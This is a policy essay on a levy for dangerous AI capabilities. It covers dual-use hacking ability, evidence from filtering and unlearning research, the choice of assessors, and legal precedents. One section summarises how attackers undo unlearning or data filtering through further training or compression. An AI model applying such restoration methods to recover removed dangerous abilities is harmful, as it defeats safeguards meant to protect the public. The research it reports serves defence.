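Many dangerous abilities also do a great deal of good. A model that can find flaws in software helps a hacker break in, but it also helps the software's owner fix the flaws first. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) points out that designing vaccines and antibodies has much in common with making a virus more transmissible. A tax that counts only the harm gives developers a reason to remove such abilities altogether, which would also take them away from the people who use them well.

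### When removal is a mistake

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's hacking ability does $40 million of harm a year and the developer is taxed that amount. The ability also produces $100 million of benefits a year, but only $15 million of that reaches the developer as profit. The rest goes to customers who value the tool at more than its price, and to people whose bank or hospital becomes harder to hack. If the developer removes the ability, it saves $40 million in tax and loses $15 million in profit, a net gain of $25 million. Society avoids $40 million of harm but gives up $100 million of benefits, a net loss of $60 million.

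Now suppose the ability does only $30 million of good and nothing else changes. The developer still removes it, but this time society gains $10 million. The developer makes the same choice in both cases because it compares the tax with its own profit, not the harm with the total benefit. Removal is a mistake whenever the harm is larger than the developer's profit but smaller than the total benefit.

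A petrol duty mostly avoids this problem because the driver gets nearly all the benefit of the trip. To get the same result for an AI ability, the government would have to subtract the benefits to everyone except the developer from the tax. Those benefits are $85 million in the first case, so the developer should receive $45 million instead of paying. They are $15 million in the second case, so the developer should pay $25 million, which is still enough to make it remove the ability.

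The benefit and harm of removing an ability also depend on what other models are on the market. If a rival sells an equally good model, neither defenders nor attackers lose much when one developer removes the ability.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic chose to keep Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, which serves both attack and defence, and to restrict who could use the model. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, removing the ability would probably have made the model a worse programmer as well.

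According to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox users are safer as a result but paid Anthropic nothing for it, so a developer weighing tax against profit would ignore their benefit.

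Finding a flaw makes no one safer until it is fixed. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Anthropic expected many more fixes because most reports were recent, but said that some overworked maintainers had asked it to slow down. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws of all kinds in June. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found the low number of fixes suspicious and objected that Anthropic was withholding details. After five months, the security firm VulnCheck still thought AI tools were very useful for finding flaws but could not reconcile Anthropic's published figures.

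In the example, whether the ability is worth $100 million or $30 million could depend largely on how fast volunteers can write patches. Companies that fix their own code are faster than volunteers. Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability in particular during training, with no tax involved. The model was still better than its predecessor at difficult programming, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show how much hacking ability the training removed.

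### Filtering, unlearning and switching off

A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to unlearn it afterwards, or leave the ability in place and block its use.

In the best-known test of filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They compiled a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on risky biology, and their strictest filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of the keywords, or about 8% of the main training data. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the keyword filter would have dropped. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

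The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to biological threats, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training by an attacker on 300 million tokens of text about such threats, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and no defence in the study stopped an attacker who both supplied such information and trained the model further. The models were also much weaker than frontier ones, and the tests covered factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

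Filtering training data to remove one ability harms neighbouring subjects more than distant ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to biology for the same loss of medical ability. Their largest model still lost a little ability in biology, but had no measurable loss in more distant subjects.

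Unlearning is cheaper to try because the developer doesn't have to train a new model, but it is easier to undo. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) bases its method on the explanation that ordinary unlearning damages parts of the model that harmless skills also use, and that an attacker's further training repairs them. Unlearning became vulnerable once it lowered general performance by even 0.1%. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) concludes that models often learn to suppress the knowledge instead of losing it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, a common way to run it on cheaper hardware.

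Some newer methods preserve useful skills better. Ronchetti's method changes the model only along internal directions that matching harmless questions barely use. On one small model, it cut harmful answers from 22.5% to 3.9% without reducing accuracy on the harmless questions. On another, it cut them only from 30.6% to 23.3%, so protecting the good uses can leave most of the danger in place.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared several methods on models with about a billion parameters, again with medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the neighbouring skill to keep. Its method filters the training data and periodically trains the model to get worse at predicting medical text. In the table, a higher loss means worse answers to test questions, and increases are measured against a model trained on unfiltered data.

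| Method | Increase in medical loss | Increase in biology loss | Biology lost per unit of medicine | Tokens of medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 2.09 million |

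Unlearning appeared to remove the most before any attack, but an attacker could undo it almost as easily as they could undo plain filtering. An assessor who tested these models without attacking them would therefore give unlearning the largest tax cut, even though the removal barely lasts under attack. Rathi and Radford found an even larger gap in durability. Restoring their unlearned model took one-thirteenth as much medical text as restoring the model trained with tokens removed.

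Even suppression during training could be undone with only about 0.01% as much text as the model had originally trained on. Removal seems far more durable in O'Brien and colleagues' models, but the tests differed. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi counted a removal as undone once the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. In any case, tax relief for removing a capability should depend on how the model performs after the assessor has tried to restore that capability.

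Switching an ability off, as with Claude Fable 5, leaves the knowledge in the model and can block some honest work. But the developer can switch the ability back on for a trusted customer, whereas it can't easily add knowledge the model never learned.

A levy on raw ability gives no credit for safeguards, so it rewards filtering training data but not switching the ability off. Filtering lasts longest, but it takes the ability from defenders too, while switching the ability off lets them keep it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which a filtered model can consult a database of sensitive knowledge only when working for trusted users. This would probably suit vaccine research better than security work, since hacking depends more on general programming skill, which a database can't supply.

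### Cameras that stopped at 29 minutes

Manufacturers have limited a useful feature to avoid a charge before. For years, many digital cameras in the EU stopped recording video just short of 30 minutes. EU customs law had separate classes for digital cameras and video camera recorders, which a 2017 court ruling lists (BAILII). A camera counted as a video camera recorder if it could record for at least 30 minutes in one go, at a resolution of 800 × 600 or more and at least 23 frames per second.

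Still cameras were duty-free. The online discussion *Why do cameras stop recording after 30 minutes?* quotes a European Parliament document that puts the duty on video camera recorders at 4.9% or 14%. At the lower rate, the duty on a camera worth €500 at the border is €24.50. TechRadar's *Video A-Z* confirms that the 30-minute recording limit was legal, not technical.

The duty on these cameras has since ended, and the tariff lookup site Celna24 lists a 0% rate for their current class. The change probably came from an international agreement on technology products. The EU cut duties under that agreement in equal yearly steps from July 2016, according to the WTO's *Schedule CLXXIII*.

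This was another case of bunching below a threshold, and it did no good. An annoyed buyer pointed out in *how bloody stupid is eu law* (2012) that the rule could hardly raise more tax if manufacturers limited their cameras to stay below the threshold, and that he could press record again. He also wondered what would happen if someone modified a camera after importing it, which is similar to the problem of a customer retraining a filtered model.

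A levy on AI would at least prevent some harm when a developer removed an ability. But the camera example shows that even a small tax can lead manufacturers to remove a feature that most customers don't need. A few people who filmed concerts or lectures may have valued long recordings at far more than €24.50, but manufacturers set one limit for everyone. Vaccine researchers could likewise be a small share of an AI developer's customers who need the knowledge that would be cheapest for the developer to remove.

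### Paying for one task out of several

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard account of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). A worker has several tasks, but the employer can measure only one. If the employer pays more for the measured task, the worker puts more effort into it and may neglect the others, so weak incentives, or none, can work better than strong ones. For example, a teacher paid by pupils' test scores may drill them for the test and spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing.

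For a levy, the measured task is reducing a dangerous score and the unmeasured one is preserving useful skill. In the simplest version of the theory, without measurement error, the best tax per point is

h − k × d

The best tax per point of dangerous ability is h − kd, where h is the harm each point does, k is how many points of useful skill are lost for each dangerous point the developer removes, and d is what a point of useful skill is worth to people other than the developer. If h is $4 million and d is $5 million, the best tax is $3.5 million a point when k is 0.1 and $1.5 million when k is 0.5. When k is 0.9, the government should pay the developer $0.5 million a point to keep the ability. Measurement error lowers the best tax further if the developer dislikes risk.

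Research on filtering and unlearning is partly an attempt to reduce k. Glarou and Jaggi's ratios of lost biology to lost medicine are a very rough guide to k, since they come from small models and a harmless subject. With the same invented values for h and d, the ratio of 0.35 for filtering documents would justify a tax of about $2.3 million a point, and the ratio of 0.14 for suppression during training would justify about $3.3 million. A better removal method therefore justifies a higher tax. But the developer chooses the method, and a tax on the dangerous score alone gives it little reason to choose one that spares skills its customers don't pay for.

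### Protecting the good uses

If the tax were charged on use, the government could refund the portion charged on use by vetted defenders. In the first example, if these defenders accounted for 80% of use and the refund were proportional, the developer's bill would fall from $40 million to $8 million. That is less than its $15 million profit, so the developer would keep the ability.

Anthropic already vets such customers. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers:

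| Tier | Main work it covers | Who can get it | Target time for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

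A refund for each approved customer would give developers an incentive to approve doubtful ones. A tax agency would have to audit the approvals and recover refunds for customers who turned out not to be defenders. Strict vetting also excludes some honest customers. For example, Anthropic may refuse an organisation if it can't verify the organisation's identity, or if a government could force the organisation to hand over its access.

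Refunds that make searching for flaws cheaper may also help less than paying more people to write patches, because Project Glasswing found flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund of credits that goes partly to patching widely used open-source software. A government could spend some of the levy's revenue the same way, or pay maintainers directly. This would increase the benefits of the ability to find flaws, but a developer that got none of those benefits would still have a reason to remove it.

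Taxing different dangers at different rates would need no vetting. Suppose each point of skill at designing pathogens does $20 million of harm, with d still at $5 million and k at 0.3. The formula gives a tax of $18.5 million a point. If each point of hacking skill does $4 million of harm, and k is 0.7 because attack and defence overlap more, the tax is only $0.5 million a point. Setting separate rates for finding flaws and exploiting them would be harder, because defenders also write exploits to check that a flaw is real. Rates by domain are crude, but probably the best option for models with public weights, whose developers can't choose their users.

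For models that stay on the developer's servers, the levy could depend on who can use a dangerous ability instead of whether the model has it. Suppose the developer in the first example could limit the ability to vetted defenders. Its profit from the ability would fall to $8 million and the total benefit to $75 million, but the harm would fall to $3 million.

| What the developer does | Profit after a tax on ability | Profit after a tax on access | Net gain to society |
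|---|---|---|---|
| Offers the ability to everyone | −$25 million | −$25 million | $60 million |
| Offers it only to vetted defenders | −$32 million | $5 million | $72 million |
| Removes it | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A tax on ability leads the developer to remove the ability, while a tax on access leads it to limit access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which is also best for society. Limiting access can also make removal unnecessary when the benefits are smaller. In the second example, where the ability did only $30 million of good, selling it only to vetted defenders might preserve $22 million of that good while causing $3 million of harm.

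If the model also had the 2% yearly chance of theft from the earlier example, the developer's tax bill would rise by $20 million, and the developer would remove the ability even though society would still gain $52 million from keeping it. Keeping the ability would be worthwhile for the developer only if it cut the chance of theft below 0.5% or the government gave it credit for some of the benefits to others.

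A charge on access would also strengthen developers' role as gatekeepers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to the Mythos Preview programme. Anthropic then admitted about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). If the tax rose with each customer, a developer would prefer a few hundred large companies to thousands of volunteer maintainers, whose software may need the help more. The charge should therefore depend on the risk each kind of customer adds, with a rate close to zero for maintainers who can only scan their own projects.

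## Who should assess the models

The people who set a charge on access would have to test each model, judge its safeguards and decide how risky its customers are, while a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake argued for a lower charge. Tax agencies, government safety institutes, private auditors and insurers could each try to do this, but all of them lack something important.

### Four candidates

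A tax agency already has the legal powers needed to assess a tax on AI models. The US Internal Revenue Service can demand a company's records, must keep them confidential and can collect unpaid tax years later. But it has no laboratory for testing AI models, and tax audits often start so late that the developer might already have retired the model.

Government institutes have more of the skill needed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and with recruiting good technical staff although it pays less than private companies. But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It has also announced on its website a deeper research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it would be helping to tax.

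Private auditors have a conflict of interest because the company they audit usually hires and pays them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, adds that hardly anyone is qualified to audit frontier AI yet. Khan was examining OpenAI's proposed federal law, under which the government would certify private assessors. The US government already does this for the cloud services its agencies buy, because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. There are only about five frontier developers, so Khan thinks government testers might be quicker to set up and harder to capture, though a mixture of government and private assessors could make sense if the number of models grows.

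Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, prefers several competing private bodies authorised by the government. A developer that chose to join one and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but competition between assessors is much harder to defend when they determine a developer's tax bill.

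Suppose three auditors differ in how hard they push a model, so that their average scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each test also has the usual 5 points of noise. A model has a true ability of 55%, and its developer owes $200 million in tax if the measured score crosses 50%. If an official picks the auditor at random, the developer has a 76% chance of paying. If the developer can pick the most lenient of the three, the chance is 55%, and the expected tax falls from $152 million to $110 million.

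Of the four possible assessors, only an insurer would lose its own money by underestimating the danger. But it also wants to keep the customer, and it has very little to base a price on.

| | Tax agency | Government institute | Private auditor | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Strong on accounts, almost none on AI | Good, but companies pay more | Good in a few firms | Good at pricing, would have to hire testers |
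| Access | Can compel records | Voluntary in the UK and US | Whatever the contract allows | A condition of cover |
| Independence | High | Exposed to politics and to developers' goodwill | Low if the developer chooses and pays | Mixed |
| Secrecy | Strict legal duty | Can handle classified material | Depends on the contract | Weak if investors need the results |
| Speed | Slow | Weeks, if it has the staff | Fast | Fast for renewals, slow for new risks |
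| Who pays | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | The developer | The developer, through premiums |

The tax agency and the institute are strong in different places, which suggests giving each of them part of the job.

### Testing in one agency, collecting in another

The US Gas Guzzler Tax already separates assessment from collection. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) determines each car model's fuel economy, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects $1,000 to $7,700 on each car whose fuel economy is too low. The IRS therefore doesn't need to know how to test cars, and the EPA gains nothing from a higher tax bill. Carmakers run most of the tests in their own laboratories, and the EPA repeats a small share of them. Those repeat tests caught Hyundai and Kia, which had overstated the fuel economy of many of their cars and agreed in 2014 to pay a $100 million penalty.

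Fuel economy is easier to measure than a dangerous capability. Australia's Research and Development Tax Incentive requires a harder judgement about whether a company's work was experimental. Companies register their projects with a statutory board, Industry Innovation and Science Australia, which can examine them and decide whether they qualify. The Australian Taxation Office checks the spending and grants the tax relief. The board's findings bind the tax office, so a company can't reargue the science with tax officials who lack the expertise to judge it.

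A company can also ask the Australian board for a finding in advance. AI developers would value a similar option, because they could learn a model's tier before deciding whether to release it. But the board relies heavily on companies' own descriptions of their work, and registering a project does not guarantee that it qualifies. An assessor of AI models that worked this way would find most of its mistakes after the developer had filed its return.

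US deposit insurance comes closest to charging companies for an expert's opinion of how dangerous they are. Banks pay premiums to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. For banks with at least $10 billion in assets, the FDIC combines financial measures with ratings from government examiners, who look at matters such as the quality of a bank's loans and of its managers. Under the rates that took effect in 2023, a bank with a score between 30 and 90 pays roughly

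5 + 27 × (1.4245 × (score/100)³ − 0.0385)

cents a year for each $100 of its assessment base, which is about its assets minus its equity. The FDIC can then move the score by up to 15 points, in either direction, for risks that the formula misses.

That discretion is worth a lot of money. For a bank with a base of $100 billion, before some further adjustments, the premium works out as follows:

| Score | Yearly premium |
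|---|---|
| 45 (moved down 15 points) | $75 million |
| 60 (the formula's result) | $123 million |
| 75 (moved up 15 points) | $202 million |

A capability levy could copy several parts of the way banks are assessed. The rate rises smoothly, so crossing a threshold doesn't cause a sudden jump in the charge. Assessors can use their judgement, but only within a limit known in advance. Examiners have a legal right of access. A bank generally may not publish its rating, and a similar rule for AI models would help if a model's score pointed attackers towards a useful tool.

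Bank examiners can still act too late. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to act on those they found. The FDIC also has much better evidence than an AI assessor would, because more than 500 US banks failed between 2008 and 2023 and it can check which measures predicted those failures. An AI assessor would have no comparable record of catastrophes to check its measures against.

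### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay private assessors comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India. The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change that system for about half of 473 plants.

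The regulator randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other teams remeasured the same pollution at a random sample of the plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched these checks. The remaining plants kept the old system, but the researchers independently measured pollution there too.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much as sugary drinks and camera recordings were kept just below the level at which a tax applied. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant met the standard when it did not.

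Many auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully at the plants where the rules had changed. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so training would not have solved the problem.

The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme polluters. This is encouraging for a levy because it suggests that honest measurement can change companies' behaviour even when the rules and penalties stay the same.

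The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one mattered most. Copying only the random assignment might achieve much less. But a levy could fairly easily include the whole arrangement. Each developer would pay a fixed fee into a pool for every model, and the tax agency or the institute would choose the auditor.

Spot checks would be harder to do for AI models than for factories in Gujarat, where a second team could put an instrument in the same chimney. If a second team tested a model with the same weak prompts, it would only repeat the low score. The checking team should therefore be free to use better methods, and the auditor should earn a bonus for finding abilities that the checkers confirm, not only for agreeing with them.

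Random assignment also works less well in a small market. If only three firms can test a frontier model, each developer will be assigned each firm every few years, and an auditor might go easy on a company that could later hire it for other work. The law would have to ban that work for some time before and after an audit.

### What an insurer can and cannot price

Insurers set the price of car insurance from millions of past accidents. They could do something similar for frequent, limited AI losses, such as copyright claims, once enough had occurred. But *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a commentary by Reti and Weil in AI Frontiers, explains that the market cannot currently insure against AI catastrophes because there is no stable record of losses and one disaster could cost more than any single insurer has.

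A clean record so far is weak evidence that the models are safe. Suppose developers have run 100 frontier models for a year each without a catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence level, this is consistent with a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to about 3% for each model. If a catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage, the fair yearly premium for one model could be anything from almost nothing to $300 million. By the time developers had another 100 model-years of experience, the models would have changed.

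Even an accurate premium leaves out much of the harm a model could do. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer has no reason to charge more for a model that could do $100 billion of damage than for one that could do $1 billion. The insurer also charges only for harm that a court would make the developer pay for. Ball's protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse would therefore remove from the premium much of the harm a capability levy is meant to cover.

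Reti and Weil would turn to investors, using the catastrophe bonds that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors' money would sit in safe assets in a separate company, and the developer would pay them yearly interest, called a coupon. If a defined AI disaster happened, some or all of the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. They guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top:

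coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could hold $350–500 million. According to AI Frontiers, this could grow to $3–5 billion within years, particularly if governments made cover compulsory.

Each developer would also pay a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. A standards body or industry group might build the index from the work of evaluators such as METR and the UK institute. The bonds would therefore still need an assessor to rate each developer before anyone could set its surcharge.

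The coupon would be a poor basis for a tax too. On $500 million of cover, the expected payout is $10 million a year, but the developers would pay $50 million. Much of the difference compensates investors for not knowing the risk, and for the chance that an AI disaster would also make their technology shares fall sharply. The bond would also cover only 1% of the damage from a $50 billion disaster.

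Comparing developers might be more useful. If two of them had the same index rating but investors wanted 10% from one and 14% from the other, the assessor should find out why. How useful the comparison is depends on what triggers a payout. A court judgment against one company ties the bond to that company but can take years. A technical trigger, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is faster but hard to define well. If the bonds paid out whenever industry-wide losses passed some level, they would all be triggered at once, and the assessor could learn little about any one developer from their prices.

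Reti and Weil think that if nobody would buy a bond, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might just as easily mean that investors didn't understand the risk.

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) considers a similar problem in biology. Some influenza experiments might help prevent a pandemic but might also start one. A study for the US government estimated the risks in numbers but described the benefits only in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. The paper proposes estimating only the risk, converting it into a price and adding that to the cost of the research. Funders would then decide whether the work was worth its full cost. The price could come from a central risk assessment or from compulsory liability insurance.

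Central assessment suits AI better than assessment by insurers, who would have to estimate the risk from the same tests as everyone else and would charge extra for their own uncertainty. The central assessor would also have a narrower job, because it wouldn't have to decide whether a model is worth building. However, some abilities, such as finding software flaws, can benefit people other than the developer, so someone would still have to set lower tax rates for them.

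### Who tests AI models now

In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department, is responsible for assessing models. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the UK's institute gets. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its reports on models.

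The centre's officials now report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Critics worry that politics could change or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year, and thinks that at that level a shortage of experts would limit the centre more than a shortage of computing power.

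FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale has produced a benchmark, DualChem, to help agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a levy that used DualChem would rely on a company partly owned by one of the firms paying the levy.

Much of the rest is secret. A June executive order provides for classified benchmarks, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it a month later. Secret tasks would suit a levy because they are harder to cheat on, but companies need to know the method the government uses to calculate their tax.

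On September 29, the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee the whole process. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, and ABC News found that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

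In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and wants the law to require them. This could suit a levy well. Ball points out that developers change their models almost weekly, and an embedded evaluator would notice changes that a yearly test missed. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much more an outsider can find with access to the private version. But a company can ask evaluators it has invited to leave, so evaluators whose findings set a tax would need a legal right to stay.

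State law is starting to require some outside checks. California, New York and Illinois now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois will also be the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

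These audits will create a profession of auditors that a levy could use, but they may not produce the capability measurements it would need. Khan notes that the audits in OpenAI's proposal, which builds on the state laws, would mainly check whether a company followed its own safety framework. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without learning how well another team would have done with the same model.

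### When the tester starts setting the tax

The UK institute's access already depends on decisions it does not control. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted. Its findings did not affect developers' taxes when this happened. If they could add $180 million to a developer's tax bill, few developers would volunteer access.

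The law would have to compel developers to give the assessor access to their models, as the EU's AI Act now does. The assessor would then have a copy of the model, but not necessarily the developer's help in using it. Today a developer has some reason to tell an institute it is on good terms with which tools and prompts work best. Under a levy, it would answer only the questions it had to. Without that help, the tests could miss some of the model's abilities, and the government could lose far more in tax than it spends on testing. The assessor would need staff who could elicit those abilities on their own, and AI companies pay such people more than anyone else.

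Safety research could also suffer. Today, an engineer who notices a worrying new ability might mention it to the institute so that both sides can study it, but a company lawyer would probably stop this if the ability were taxable. American pilots were similarly reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so since 1976 NASA has collected their reports instead and removed the names before sharing them.

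A government could keep a research institute separate from the body that scores models for tax. Removing developers' names from the institute's findings would achieve little, since there are five developers and anyone in the field could guess which one had built the model. The institute would have to withhold the findings themselves from the scoring body, except perhaps in an emergency. The two bodies would also compete for the same few experts, which is a serious problem when the American centre has $10 million a year.

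Taxing measured capability would also give developers more reason to influence the tests. Under OpenAI's proposal, the centre would develop its methods with AI companies and rely partly on measurements they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Leaving companies out altogether isn't realistic, because they have most of the expertise. Khan suggests publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and giving the public body the final say. Staff who used to work for a developer should not score its models, and assessors should have to wait before taking a job at a company taxed on the basis of their assessments.

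Political pressure could do as much damage. An official could reward a friendly company by changing its score by just two points, enough to move it down a tier in the invented schedule. Such favours would be worth less if the tax rate rose smoothly with the score, and a fixed limit on how far officials can adjust a score, like the FDIC's 15 points, would cap them. A director with a fixed term would be harder to pressure than an acting one. How much of this Congress could legally delegate to an expert body is a separate question.

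A levy would handle testing delays better than a licence. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline for testing it, so the system would be weakest when the testers were busiest. A tax assessor that fell behind wouldn't have to choose between blocking a model and approving it untested. The developer could release the model and pay a presumed bill, which the agency could correct, with interest, when the tests were done.

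The tests should be easy to fund. If a government assessed 30 models a year at an average of $3 million each, it would spend $90 million, less than half of what one top-tier model would owe under the hypothetical tax schedule. A flat fee per model could cover this. The assessor should not keep a share of the tax, because that would give it a reason to find danger, just as the developer has a reason to hide it.

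## Whether the law would allow it

No court has ruled on a capability levy, so judges would have to reason from cases about other charges, including ones on child labour, machine guns, oil pipelines and social media. Many of those cases depended on whether a payment was a tax, a fee or a penalty. Broadly, a tax raises revenue, a fee covers the cost of something the government does, and a penalty punishes an unlawful act. Other cases depended on how much the legislature had left for officials to decide.

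### A tax, a fee or a penalty

In 1918 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on interstate trade in goods from factories that used child labour. Congress responded by taxing employers 10% of their net profit for the year if they knowingly employed children below certain ages or worked them too long. A North Carolina furniture company paid about $6,300 for employing one boy under 14 and sued to get the money back.

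In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), the Court held that the charge was really a penalty. The company would have owed the same 10% for one child on one day as for 500 children all year. An employer that honestly mistook a child's age owed nothing, and the law usually excuses such mistakes for offences but not for taxes on income. Labour officials could also inspect the factory, although checking on working children isn't a normal part of collecting taxes.

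A levy with a few large tiers would have the first of these weaknesses. In the hypothetical three-tier schedule, a developer owes $180 million more at a score of 71 than at 69. That jump is as poorly matched to the harm as 10% of profit was to one day's work. A charge that rises smoothly would therefore be legally safer as well as less wasteful. The levy should also not depend on what the developer knew about its model, so fines for hiding test results, which do depend on that, belong in a separate part of the law.

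The nearest American precedent for taxing dangerous things is the National Firearms Act of 1934, which covered machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns. Dealers owed $200 a year, and each transfer of a weapon cost another $200, roughly the price of a submachine gun at the time. A dealer convicted of not paying the yearly tax argued that it was a penalty meant to suppress the trade. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the tax in *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), reasoning that every tax discourages something and that judges should not look for hidden motives behind one that raises some revenue. Even a tiny amount of revenue was enough, as only 27 dealers had paid the tax in 1934 and 22 in 1935.

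This helps the legal case for a capability levy, which would also have few payers and an openly regulatory purpose. But the firearms tax came with little regulation beyond registration. A levy that also required particular safeguards and gave inspectors free access to a developer's offices would look more like the child labour law.

The Court returned to the question in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), which concerned a payment that some Americans without health insurance would owe for each year from 2014. Congress had called the payment a penalty, but the Court upheld it as a tax. It could never exceed the price of insurance, so people had a real choice, and about four million a year were expected to pay. They would owe it regardless of their state of mind. The Internal Revenue Service would collect it with their usual tax returns, and someone who went without insurance and paid would have broken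 no law.

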